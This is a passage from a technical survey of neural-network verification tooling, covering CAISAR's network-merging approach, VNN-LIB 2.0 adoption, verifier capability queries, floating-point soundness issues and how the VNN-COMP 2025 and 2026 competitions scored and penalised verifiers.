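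Property reduction is slightly older than DNNV. According to DNNV's *Publications*, it comes from an earlier paper on finding violations with adversarial attacks, which are programs that search for inputs that fool a network.

### CAISAR: models and datasets as values

CAISAR can move more of a specification into the network, including arithmetic on the inputs and calls to other networks. Its users write specifications in WhyML, the language of Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. In *CAISAR*, Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) preferred WhyML to the Python-based DNNP because other verification platforms already used WhyML and it gave stronger theoretical guarantees.

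Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, describe how the language treats models and datasets as ordinary values. The following specification, adapted from one of theirs, requires the first scores of two networks to stay within 0.1 of each other:

```
goal close_scores:
  let f = Model.read_model "original.onnx" in
  let g = Model.read_model "retrained.onnx" in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 2 ->
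    (forall i. 0 <= i < 2 -> (0.0:t) .<= x[i] .<= (1.0:t)) ->
    let a = (f @@ x)[0] in
    let b = (g @@ x)[0] in
    .- (0.1:t) .<= a .- b .<= (0.1:t)
```

`read_model` loads an ONNX file, and `@@` applies a network to a vector. The type `t` is a floating-point number, and a dot marks operations on these numbers, so `.-` is subtraction. Arrows mean "implies".

A similar function, `read_dataset`, loads labelled examples from a CSV file, so a specification can state a property for every example in the file. In the 2022 version, the dataset was not part of the specification, and the sample goal required robustness around "all" inputs `a`. If "all" is taken literally, no classifier that ever changes its label can meet this goal, because some inputs lie right next to the point where the label changes. Naming the dataset in the specification shows readers which inputs the author meant.

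CAISAR turns such a specification into queries in two stages. In the first, *interpretation*, it loads the files, calculates everything that has a known value and writes out quantifiers over finite lists. In the example, "for all i" becomes separate limits on `x[0]` and `x[1]`. This works only if CAISAR can determine the length of each vector, so the specification includes `has_length`.

WhyML itself does not define the neural-network operations, so CAISAR's interpreter determines what `read_model` and `@@` mean. Users therefore have to trust this new code as well as the established parts of Why3.

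### Merging two networks into one

In the second stage, CAISAR converts each model into its own ONNX-like graph format and looks for parts of the specification that VNN-LIB cannot express but a network operator can compute. It adds those parts to the model's graph and removes them from the formula.

Alberti and colleagues illustrate this with two networks, called f and g here. f has one input and one output, while g has two inputs and one output. The requirement is that, for all x0, x1 and e within given limits,

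g(f(x1), x1 + e) + f(x0) > 0.

A VNN-LIB 1.0 query cannot state this, because it involves two networks, feeds the output of one into the other, and calculates with an input before passing it on. CAISAR builds a third network, h, that computes the whole left side:

1. h takes one vector containing x0, x1 and e, and three Gather operators each select one of these values.
2. An Add operator computes x1 + e.
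3. One copy of f receives x0 and another receives x1.
4. A Concat operator joins f(x1) and x1 + e into the two-element vector that g expects.
5. A final Add operator sums g's output and f(x0).

Suppose f(z) = ReLU(z − 0.5) and g(u, v) = ReLU(v − u). At x0 = 0.6, x1 = 0.8 and e = 0.1, the copies of f return 0.1 and 0.3, and x1 + e is 0.9. So g returns 0.6 and h returns 0.7. The query needs only the limits on the three inputs and the condition that h's output is at most 0. Any VNN-LIB 1.0 tool can express both.

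Earlier versions of CAISAR let users write specifications with several networks but could not turn them into queries. The version 2.0 announcement presents graph editing as the solution. Version 5.0 (December 2025) added global robustness over a whole input domain, according to OCaml's *package caisar* (2025).

CAISAR could move more of a specification into the network, but Alberti and colleagues restrict the method to simple linear arithmetic because few verifiers support some ONNX operators, such as If. Like Vehicle, CAISAR does not support alternating quantifiers. Alberti and colleagues consider it an open question how much of a specification should be part of the network.

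### ACAS Xu in its original units

For ACAS Xu, a CAISAR user can write property 1 with its limits of 55,947.691 feet and a score of 1,500, along with functions that scale the inputs and convert the score back. CAISAR adds the scaling before the network and the conversion after it, so the verifier receives a larger network and limits in the original units.

Alberti and colleagues ran all ten properties in both forms, each on one of the 45 networks. They used the verifiers Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum, and Marabou's Python interface, maraboupy. Most of the timeouts came after about four minutes.

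| Tool | Scaled limits, original network | Original units, edited network |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 6 proved, 1 violated, 2 timeouts, 1 crash | 10 failures |
| maraboupy | 6 proved, 2 violated, 2 timeouts | 4 violated, 6 timeouts |
| PyRAT | 6 proved, 4 timeouts | 2 proved, 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 8 proved, 2 violated | 6 proved, 1 violated, 3 crashes |

Marabou failed every time on the edited networks because it does not support Concat. PyRAT's verdicts never changed, but it finished only properties 1 and 2 and took longer on both. Property 1 took 11 seconds instead of 8, and property 2 took 38 seconds instead of 19.

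nnenum did much better. Its three crashes came from a known bug in the part that reads ONNX files, and on the other seven properties it gave the same answers as before in almost the same time. Property 9 had the largest slowdown, from 6 seconds to 9. The cost of an edited network therefore depends heavily on the verifier.

maraboupy's results are the most worrying. It reported violations of properties 4, 5 and 9 on the edited networks within about five seconds, although it had itself proved the scaled versions. It also reported a violation of property 10 in both forms, while Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum all proved the scaled version. The team traced an inconsistency to differences between Marabou and its Python interface, which supports more ONNX operators, and reported it to the developers. For property 10, the tool had also warned about numerical problems. CAISAR writes 64-bit constants while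 the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit numbers, which may have contributed.

Running the original network on the reported inputs, as DNNV does, should have exposed these false violations. Comparing several verifiers also revealed them, which supports CAISAR's aim of sending one specification to many tools. But an engineer who used only maraboupy would have received four answers, all wrong.

### Support vector machines

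CAISAR can also translate a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, into its graph format. A support vector machine compares the input with selected training examples, called support vectors, and uses weighted sums of the results to choose between two classes. With more than two classes, it makes this choice for every pair and picks the class chosen most often. The translation represents all these steps as network operators, so neural-network verifiers can analyse the support vector machine.

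Alberti and colleagues tested local robustness on ten images of handwritten digits, comparing PyRAT, called through CAISAR, with SAVer, a verifier for support vector machines. Both tools gave the same result for every image, with eight robust and two not. SAVer took 35 to 53 milliseconds per image, while PyRAT took 19 to 22 seconds, roughly 350 to 550 times as long.

Twenty seconds may be acceptable for a property that SAVer cannot check, since SAVer handles only robustness and no longer seems to be under active development. The experiment tested no such property, so it is stronger evidence that the translation is correct than that it is useful.

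### Composed networks

The most ambitious test fed the output of one network into another. The property required that, for each example in a dataset, changing the first network's input by up to 0.01 would leave a chosen class with the highest score in the second network. With a one-hour limit for each tool, nnenum and PyRAT timed out, and maraboupy reported that the property was invalid. Because maraboupy gave false counterexamples on ACAS Xu, its answer deserves little confidence unless it is checked on the original networks.

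Alberti and colleagues also tried a specification like `close_scores` above, with five inputs and a permitted difference of 0.125, but every verifier timed out. CAISAR could express both properties and pass them to the verifiers, but the experiments produced no proofs about two networks.

Two verifiers also needed small changes to accept the edited networks. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the software package for an earlier version of the paper, includes a patch that removes Marabou's requirement that all inputs have the same shape, and another that lets an input appear more than once in a graph that nnenum reads. Its documentation says this "somewhat contradicts" the paper's claim that CAISAR works with existing verifiers without modifying them, but adds that the patches affect only how the tools read files, not how they reason.

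### Agate: the whole query as one model

David Shriver, the lead developer of DNNV, extended this idea in Agate, a verifier he entered in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate combines an ONNX file and a VNN-LIB 2.0 query into a single model that represents the whole problem. Unlike DNNV, it doesn't create a separate network for each alternative.

In the worked example, DNNV's added layers produce a sum Z0 for each alternative, and the sum is zero when an input violates the property in that way. These sums could be combined by taking the smallest, which is zero when an input violates the property in at least one of these ways. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers with one more ReLU, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

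Agate came last of the 13 tools, but its rank is weak evidence about the approach. Shriver describes it as an early implementation with basic search and bound propagation, and a last-minute bug made some of its counterexamples invalid. It also could not yet read strict inequalities.

### What the added layers cost

Roy and colleagues object that merged files are not the files people deploy. This objection applies to both toolkits, but it is less convincing for scaling, because the deployed system also has to perform scaling somewhere. A network that includes the scaling may represent the running system better than the ONNX file alone, if the software around the deployed network uses the same constants.

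Someone still has to establish that the edited network is faithful. CAISAR can save the edited network as an ONNX file, so an engineer can inspect it and compare its outputs with the original's on test inputs. That would catch most gross errors, but it could miss errors that occur only on untested inputs.

The choice of operators also affects which verifiers accept the network. DNNV's output check uses only fully connected layers and ReLUs, which almost every verifier supports. CAISAR relies on Gather and Concat, and Marabou rejected all ten ACAS Xu problems because of Concat alone. CAISAR also splits the input into separate numbers and reassembles them, whereas verifiers work best on whole tensors. Alberti and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to this.

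For ACAS Xu, the extra operators were avoidable. Scaling an input means subtracting a constant and dividing by another, so it can be folded into the weights of the first layer, just as DNNV folds batch normalisation into the layer before it. The score conversion can be folded into the last layer in the same way. The resulting network would be the same size as the original and accept inputs in feet and radians, and even Marabou could read it. PyRAT's timeouts are therefore evidence about CAISAR's current translation, and a better one might avoid many of them.

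Folding does not help with repeated networks. In the example with f and g, the merged file contains f twice but has no equivalent of VNN-LIB 2.0's `equal-to` to mark the copies as the same. Merging is still useful for verifiers that cannot read queries about several networks.

### DNNP, CAISAR and Vehicle compared

The three high-level languages differ in what they check before verification and in how they reach the verifiers:

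| | DNNP | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Python's, with few checks in advance | Checked in advance; vector lengths stated as conditions | Checked in advance, including tensor shapes |
| Quantifiers | "For all" inputs | "For all" and "exists", but not alternating | "For all" and "exists", but not alternating |
| Datasets | Any Python code | CSV files, loaded by the specification | Declared in the specification, supplied by the user |
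| Several networks | Can be named, but the published reduction covers one | Merged into one network | Kept separate in the query |
| Back ends for checking properties | 13 verifiers | 9 tools | 1 verifier, Marabou |

DNNP is the easiest to learn for someone who already writes Python, and its reduction is the best documented, with a complete algorithm and proof. But errors in a specification may appear only when the program runs, if at all. Vehicle catches the most mistakes in advance and can translate counterexamples back to the user's own quantities. CAISAR falls between the two in type checking, and is the only one of the three whose developers describe support for models other than neural networks.

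The back-end counts are not directly comparable. DNNV's count of 13 dates from 2021 and includes several closely related tools. CAISAR's nine include three general-purpose logic solvers, a testing tool and SAVer, which accepts only support vector machines. Vehicle's documentation lists one supported verifier, but the same specification can also be used for training or in a proof assistant.

The two routes can also work together. Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* lists DNNV as a possible future back end. Vehicle would then translate the engineer's quantities into network variables, and DNNV would adapt the resulting problem to each verifier.

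## Which verifiers can read which queries?

Verifiers don't have to support all of VNN-LIB 2.0. SobolBox still reads only version 1.0 files, while PyRAT accepts queries about several inputs and several networks. A user, or a program such as Vehicle, therefore has to check which verifiers can handle a query before sending it.

Some of the earlier examples demand much more of a verifier than others:

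| Query | Networks declared | What the verifier must handle |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu property 1 | 1 | A range for each input and a limit on one output |
| Robustness of the two-input network | 1 | A range for each input and a comparison of two outputs |
| Steering in a crosswind | 1 | Weighted sums that mix inputs and outputs |
| Monotonicity | 2 | Comparisons between the inputs of two runs |
| Any query with a limit on `(* X[0] X[1])` | 1 or more | Products of variables |

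A tool built for VNN-LIB 1.0 can probably handle only the first two. Even a verifier that can read the whole query fails if the network's ONNX file contains an operator it doesn't support.

### Logics

SMT-LIB has the same problem, since few solvers can reason about every kind of data it covers. It therefore defines *logics*, which are named fragments of the language. Examples are QF_LRA, the linear fragment mentioned earlier, and QF_NRA, which also allows products of variables. An SMT-LIB file normally names its logic near the top, with a line like `(set-logic QF_LRA)`, so a solver that doesn't support that logic can reject the file at once.

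In his release announcement for VNN-LIB 2.0, Daggitt says the standard includes a set of logics in the same style, but the grammar that Roy and colleagues print has no line for naming one. A program therefore has to work out which features a query needs from the query itself.

This is mostly easy, since the program can count the network declarations and look for products of variables. It must also recognise that `(* 2.0 (+ X[0] X[1]))` is linear because one of the factors is a constant. *VNN-LIB Python* includes a function that rewrites arithmetic in linear form, which should help with such cases.

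### The command line and the "supports" command

VNN-LIB 2.0 also defines a standard command line that other programs can use to start a verifier and find out what it accepts. At present, each tool starts differently. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* describes five steps in MATLAB: load the network, load the property, create the set of inputs, choose the method and run the verification. Anyone calling NNV from another program has to write code for these steps, and different code for the next verifier.

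A verifier that follows the standard has a `supports` command, which reports the verifier's capabilities. Roy and colleagues give the example of a tool that reports accepting only queries about single networks. A program can then avoid sending it the monotonicity query, which declares two networks.

If a tool can't read all of a query, rejecting the query is much safer than skipping the part it doesn't understand. If it skips an assertion, such as `(>= V[0] X[0])` in the monotonicity query, it searches too large a set of inputs and may report a false violation. Someone can detect this error by checking the counterexample against the full query. Skipping one alternative of an `or` is worse, because the tool may miss a counterexample and wrongly return unsat.

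### The solver database

VNN-LIB's solver database lets users compare verifiers' capabilities without installing every verifier. It keeps a record for each registered release. To add one, a developer submits an installation script and a short description. An automatic process installs the verifier, runs its `supports` command, records the output and deletes the installation. It also posts the output as a comment on the submission, so people can check the record before they accept it.

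A small program called vnnfilter searches these records. The example in its documentation is:

```
vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv
```

`Conv` is the ONNX operator for convolution, and `POLY` presumably stands for polynomial arithmetic. If so, it covers all the arithmetic in VNN-LIB 2.0, because any expression built by adding, subtracting, multiplying and negating is a polynomial. vnnfilter ignores any criterion the user leaves out, so someone who needs to compare two networks but forgets to specify this may get a list that includes tools that handle only one network.

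The database records what verifiers report about themselves and is filled without running any verification queries. A verifier might list an operator as supported and still crash on a network that contains it, much as nnenum crashed on some of CAISAR's edited networks.

Some limits are also hard to express as a list of operators. According to Ladner and colleagues, Agate supports most common ONNX operators, but not when an operator's output shape depends on the input. SobolBox can run almost any network, but it returns "unknown" if more than 21,201 inputs can vary. A search by arithmetic and operators would not reveal either limit, or show whether a verifier is fast enough to be useful.

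### Shared parsers

In May 2026 Roy and colleagues knew of efforts to add parsers for OCaml and the proof assistant Rocq to the team's existing ones for C++, Python and Julia. Ladner and colleagues now list an OCaml parser as available, which should help CAISAR because it is written in OCaml.

Daggitt lists three steps for upgrading a verifier: add the library, change the code that goes through the property, and support the new command line. The second step can be the hardest. NNV's documentation shows why, with the line that loads a property:

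```
[lb, ub, prop] = load_vnnlib('property.vnnlib');
```

This produces lists of lower and upper limits for the inputs and a set of linear conditions on the outputs. The monotonicity condition `(>= V[0] X[0])` compares two inputs, so it fits none of these. A new parser can read the condition, but the verifier also needs somewhere to store it and a method that can use it. The converter in *VNN-LIB Python* presumably works only for queries that the old competition format could express.

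Daggitt claims that the new parsers are 2 to 1,000 times faster than some existing ones, but doesn't specify which verifiers or files his team tested. The difference hardly matters for small queries. *TorchVNNLIB*, a program that converts VNN-LIB files to a faster binary format, takes two to three seconds to convert 100 ACAS Xu properties, or about 0.03 seconds each, according to its developer. By comparison, the competition allows 116 seconds per query, and the tools' measured start-up overhead ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. Parsing speed matters more for large images, whose queries can contain hundreds of thousands of limits.

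The greater benefit of a shared parser is that tools accept the same files. *TorchVNNLIB* recognises five common patterns, which cover about 90% of the files its developer encountered. The remaining files include deeply nested conditions and non-standard operators. If tools use separate parsers for version 2.0, they could again differ in which files they accept. Agate's own parser, for example, did not yet accept strict inequalities.

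### Adoption in the 2026 competition

The 2025 competition came too early to use version 2.0. Its organisers presented their results at a symposium on 21 and 22 July, and Daggitt circulated the first draft of the standard on 31 July, hoping that the competition would adopt it the following year. The 2025 VNN-COMP page directed teams to CoCoNet and David Shriver's Python package, both made for version 1.0.

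A year later, all 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track had a 2.0 version. The extended track had six benchmarks, four of them available only in 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the 2.0 benchmarks, and they call the format's wide adoption "a positive signal". They plan to use only version 2.0 next year, along with the standard command line. In 2026 each team still supplied its own scripts to run its tool.

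These figures show that benchmark authors adopted the new format quickly, but they say less about the verifiers. Every regular-track query also had a 1.0 version, so a tool could complete the whole track without reading a single 2.0 file, and no query there depended on a feature that only 2.0 offers. The real test was the four benchmarks without a 1.0 version. They contain 200 of the competition's 3,618 queries, or about 6%, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds:

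| Benchmark | Network files | Queries | Feature its name suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `monotonic_acasxu_2026` | 31 | 50 | Two runs of one network |
| `isomorphic_acasxu_2026` | 50 | 50 | Two networks with the same structure but different weights |
| `adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026` | 1 | 50 | Products of variables |
| `smart_turn_multimodal_2026` | 1 | 50 | Several inputs of different kinds |

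The organisers had not yet received descriptions of these benchmarks when they published their results, so the last column is partly guesswork. None of the names suggests a test of hidden variables.

### Which tools attempted the new queries?

Each team listed the benchmarks it entered, and Ladner and colleagues also give the scores for the extended track:

| Tool | Place in regular track | 2.0-only benchmarks its team listed | Extended-track score (maximum 600) |
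|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | All four | 600.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | All four | 574.0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | All four | 478.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | None | None |
| NNV | 5 | None | 271.3 |
| CORA | 6 | The two ACAS Xu benchmarks | 158.0 |
| Bright | 7 | None | None |
| n2v | 8 | All four | 178.0 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | All four | None |
| ACT, nnenum, SobolBox, Agate | 10 to 13 | None | None |

The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion. α,β-CROWN got 600 points, so it was best or tied for best on all six benchmarks. Vibecheck lost 26 points in total, so it scored at least 74 on each. PyRAT must have scored on at least five of the six, including at least three of the 2.0-only benchmarks.

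NNV's team listed none of the six extended-track benchmarks, but NNV scored 271.3 points, which requires solving queries from at least three of them. Only two had a 1.0 version, so NNV must have solved queries from at least one benchmark without one. CORA's team listed only the two ACAS Xu benchmarks in this track, which suggests that CORA averaged 79 points on them. n2v could have earned all 178 of its points on the two benchmarks that had a 1.0 version.

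Seven of the 13 tools therefore appear to have attempted 2.0-only queries, and at least five solved some. This is a good result seven months after the standard's release. But the scores are relative, so they don't show how many of the 200 queries each tool solved. On one regular-track benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN earned the full 100 points by solving 63% of the queries.

### A small language or a rich one?

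A small language makes tools easier to compare. Ladner and colleagues note that version 1.0 was simple enough for every team to write a parser. Almost every tool could try the main benchmarks, so a wrong answer from one tool had a good chance of conflicting with a right answer from another. A query that only five tools can read gets less cross-checking.

But a small specification language can also force people to change the problem. The NN4Sys benchmark includes learned indexes, which use neural networks to predict where a database stores a record. In the original design, the first network's prediction selects which of several others runs next. Verifiers handle this switch badly or not at all, so NN4Sys uses one larger network trained to replace the whole group. A property proved for the replacement may not hold for the original. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query could declare all the original networks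 and include one alternative for each path through them.

Version 1.0 of the language was kept small, but incompatible variants still appeared. In version 2.0, a tool can declare which parts of the language it supports. Partial support is a much smaller problem than a tool that interprets the same text differently.

Roy and colleagues present SMT-LIB as the model because it connects many solvers to many other programs. According to SMT-LIB (2026), version 2.7 is fully compatible with 2.6 apart from one new command and three symbols that gained a special meaning, and it prepares for a version 3 based on a much richer logic. VNN-LIB 2.0 broke more sharply with its predecessor by changing how queries declare and name variables, so the 2026 organisers had to supply most benchmarks in both versions. Future versions would be easier to adopt if they kept existing files valid.

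An SMT logic's name identifies most of what a solver must support, but a VNN-LIB logic describes only the query, not the operators in the ONNX file. Two verifiers that support the same VNN-LIB logic may therefore support few of the same networks.

Supporting a rich language also takes work, though perhaps less than it used to. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second in both tracks. The competition's rules may now be a bigger obstacle. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, so queries that few tools can read are likely to stay in the extended track, where they don't affect the main ranking. NeuralSAT came fourth in the regular track without attempting any of those queries. The SMT competition avoids this problem by ranking solvers separately for different groups of logics.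 A similar ranking for queries about several networks would give developers more reason to support them.

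## Do verifiers that read the same query answer the same question?

Verifiers that read the same query do not always answer the same question. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries in the non-linear cruise-control benchmark and reported 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT reported 17 each. At least one query must therefore have received unsat from α,β-CROWN and sat from another tool, yet the results that Ladner and colleagues published show no penalty for any of the three.

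Two verifiers can contradict each other like this without either having a bug, because they can accept the same text and still differ in what they count as a tie, how they round numbers, or how they interpret the network file.

### Ties

Girard-Satabin, in *[doc] Fixed supported solver links, added VNN-LIB warning and added cmdline options*, an update to CAISAR's manual, warned that Marabou, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN do not accept strict inequalities. CAISAR therefore treats them as non-strict, which the warning describes as "incorrect in general" but common practice.

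In the two-input network, the scores tie at the corner (8/15, 4/15) when ε = 1/15. The right answer then depends on the last line of the query:

| Last assertion | Does a tie count as a violation? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| `(> Y[1] Y[0])` | No | unsat |
| `(>= Y[1] Y[0])` | Yes | sat |

CAISAR turns the first version into the second, so the verifier reports a false violation.

The author can't write this query exactly in decimals, because 8/15 and 4/15 have no finite decimal form. Limits of 0.5333 for x0 and 0.2667 for x1 make the permitted square slightly too large, and both versions become sat. Limits of 0.5334 and 0.2666 make it slightly too small, and both become unsat. The input (0.6, 0.15) with ε = 0.1 gives a tie that rounding cannot affect. The limits that matter are 0.5 and 0.25, which a computer stores exactly, and both scores are 0.25 at the corner.

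CAISAR's substitution of `>=` for `>` errs on the safe side for most properties. VNN-LIB has no "not", so the change can only add inputs to the set of violations. The verifier may report a false violation, which someone can detect by running the network, but an unsat answer remains valid. The opposite substitution could hide a real violation.

When sat is the good answer, the safe comparison changes from `>=` to `>`. For example, an engineer might want to confirm that some permitted input makes label 1 win outright. With the input (0.6, 0.15) and ε = 0.1, no permitted input does, but a tool that uses `>=` finds the tie and wrongly confirms that one does.

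### Rounding and the order of operations

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so adding 3 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. Now suppose part of a network adds three terms:

x + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic the result is x, so a verifier that uses real numbers can prove that the result is at least 1 whenever x lies between 1 and 3. A computer that adds from left to right gets 0 for all of these inputs, so the property fails, but one that combines the two large numbers first gets x, so the property holds.

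Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but they add thousands of terms. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that an ONNX file does not specify the order of these additions, and parallel hardware can change the order from run to run. ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running these files, can also choose between several convolution algorithms on a graphics processor, and software may merge layers to save time. Declaring a variable as `float32` therefore doesn't determine exactly which function the network computes.

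Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate the results of actual verifiers. They efficiently found inputs to a trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

A verifier that accounts for its own rounding errors can still be wrong about the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier computes correct bounds on the network's output in exact arithmetic. A practically sound one computes correct bounds on the deployed network's output, whatever order of operations and precision the computer uses. They built networks that detect the order and precision in use and change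 their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

This proves the guarantee can fail, but the networks were built to break it, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary networks break it. It matters most to anyone verifying a network from a supplier they don't trust. It also makes some claims hard to interpret. For example, PyRAT's developers say it maintains "floating-point soundness on CPU", which could refer to either kind.

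Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, where the order of operations is explicit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems with known answers, allowing 900 seconds for each. Most results were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. Some tools had a much higher error rate among their definite answers. CBMC gave 492 definite answers, of which 121 were false alarms, and PeSCo wrongly declared 10 programs safe. ESBMC did best, with 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but it left 750 problems unsolved.

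### Operators without exact definitions

Two verifiers could implement the same ONNX operator differently, even in exact arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the documentation for some operators, including max-pooling and the addition of tensors with different shapes, refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is less critical, and describes ONNX as having a mathematical semantics that meets one of its objectives "more or less".

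A formula alone would not be enough. Softmax, an operator that turns scores into probabilities, has a simple one:

softmax(a, b) = (eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ))

With scores of 100 and 0, the formula requires e¹⁰⁰, which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ and too large for a 32-bit number. A program that follows the formula literally divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"). Most programs avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from every score, which doesn't change the exact result. They return 1 and 0.

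NaN also causes problems when a property is negated to form a query. Under the usual floating-point rules, NaN is neither at most 1 nor greater than 1. An output of NaN therefore violates a property that requires the output to be at most 1, but it doesn't satisfy the query for a violation, `(> Y[0] 1.0)`. An author could add the alternative `(!= Y[0] Y[0])`, which is true only for NaN, but a verifier that uses real numbers would discard it as impossible. Roy and colleagues leave the meaning of comparisons to the network theory, so a network theory for ONNX would have to define how comparisons treat NaN.

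The ONNX working group's unfinished definitions will form a safety-related profile, often called SONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues described the group as "embryonic" in 2025. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (August 2026) calls a profile of this kind promising but says its usefulness depends on qualified tools for importing and exporting SONNX models and for generating code from them. It also criticises the format's lack of broad adoption. The helicopter team uses ordinary ONNX to hand over the trained model. It then designs the algorithm again in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software, and copies the weights across with a script, so in effect the team defines the network's meaning itself.

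### How the competition decides who is right

The competition's organisers have to settle disputes without an official definition of ONNX. In 2025 they found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so it could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the results twice, checking counterexamples once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

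Penalties rose from 62 to 495. For each tool, the number of accepted unsat answers fell by exactly as much as its penalties rose, 433 in total. A tolerance of one millionth was enough to turn all of these answers from right to wrong, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking. Rounding may have hidden real violations of some properties, while the tolerance may have created false violations of others.

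A tolerance can do this because it changes the problem. In the two-input network, with the original input (0.6, 0.2) and ε = 0.06665, the limits that matter are x0 ≥ 0.53335 and x1 ≤ 0.26665. The smallest margin is 0.00005, so the right answer is unsat. If the judges allow an error of 0.0001 in every constraint, the input (0.53325, 0.26675) becomes acceptable. Its scores are 0.2665 and 0.26675, so label 1 wins. A verifier that answers unsat has proved the original property, a verifier that returns this input has found a violation of the relaxed one, and the judges could count both answers as correct.

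Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 rules, which allow a small tolerance on outputs but none on inputs, so the input (0.53325, 0.26675) is no longer valid. The organisers recompute the outputs with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor. If the recomputed output violates the property without the tolerance, the sat answer is correct and can overturn another tool's unsat answer. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but its counterexample cannot be used to penalise another tool.

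Two tools can therefore still give contradictory answers and both earn points. In the example, the corner (0.53335, 0.26665) meets the input limits and misses a violation by 0.00005. A tool that reports this corner earns 10 points, and so does a tool that correctly proves no violation exists. This probably explains the cruise-control results. The new rule protects the tool that gave the proof from losing 150 points, but it doesn't resolve the dispute.

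Fixing the software version makes the judging repeatable, but the result can still depend on the computer. The reference outputs are rounded, and the organisers compute them on the type of machine each team chose, so in principle the same borderline input could pass for one team and fail for another. The effect of the tolerance also depends on the scale of a network's scores. For the scaled ACAS Xu scores, 0.0001 corresponds to about 0.037 in the original units, where property 1 has a limit of 1,500. If a network's scores differed by only 0.00001, every permitted input would count as a near miss.

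### How often tools received penalties

These are the penalties for "incorrect results (or missing CE)" in the regular track, where CE means counterexample:

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
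| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |

Vibecheck, Bright and n2v, which were also new in 2026, received no penalties. In 2025, penalties made up about 0.5% of all definite answers without the tolerance and 3.8% with it. In 2026, they made up about 0.7%, excluding Agate.

A penalty doesn't always mean a wrong verdict. Agate's bug made its counterexamples invalid, so it lost points even when it was right to report a violation. On safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers, Agate received 661 penalties and the two best tools each found 662 violations, so most of Agate's verdicts there were probably correct. The same may apply to NeuralSAT and nnenum, which received 140 of their 152 penalties on safeNLP, but the published totals don't separate bad counterexamples from false proofs.

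Some wrong answers may also have escaped a penalty. ACT returned unsat on all 200 queries about vision transformers, a complex type of image classifier, while α,β-CROWN did so on only 123. No tool found a violation, so ACT got the top score. Its answers may all be right, but on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark it proved only 35 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Its perfect result on such difficult networks therefore deserves checking, which the competition had no way to do. The vision-transformer benchmark's designers had already removed queries for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining queries may not be enough to expose unsound verifiers.

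### Testing verifiers against known answers

Queries whose answers the test's designer already knows can expose false proofs. SoundnessBench, which α,β-CROWN's team proposed, includes counterexamples placed where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the benchmark's 60 queries and received its only penalty of the competition on the remaining one. NeuralSAT solved 27 and received eight penalties.

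The SAT ReLU benchmark starts with 100 logical formulas about yes-or-no variables, of which 50 can be made true (are satisfiable) and 50 cannot. The designer turns each formula into a network with two outputs. The first reaches 1 when the inputs make the formula true, and the second rises above 0 if any input is not 0 or 1. Each query is whether some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second of at most 0. If the second output is exactly 0 when every input is 0 or 1, as the design suggests, a tool that treats "at most" as "less than" will wrongly return unsat for all 50 satisfiable formulas. Four tools solved all 100 queries, while SuperSimple solved 65 and received 14 penalties.

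The organisers say they will explore using such known answers as the ground truth. For now, a verifier loses points for a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, also generate problems with known answers. They tested five leading verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug. Their title refers to properties that are known to hold, so a tool that reports a violation of one must be wrong. These properties complement the hidden violations in SoundnessBench.

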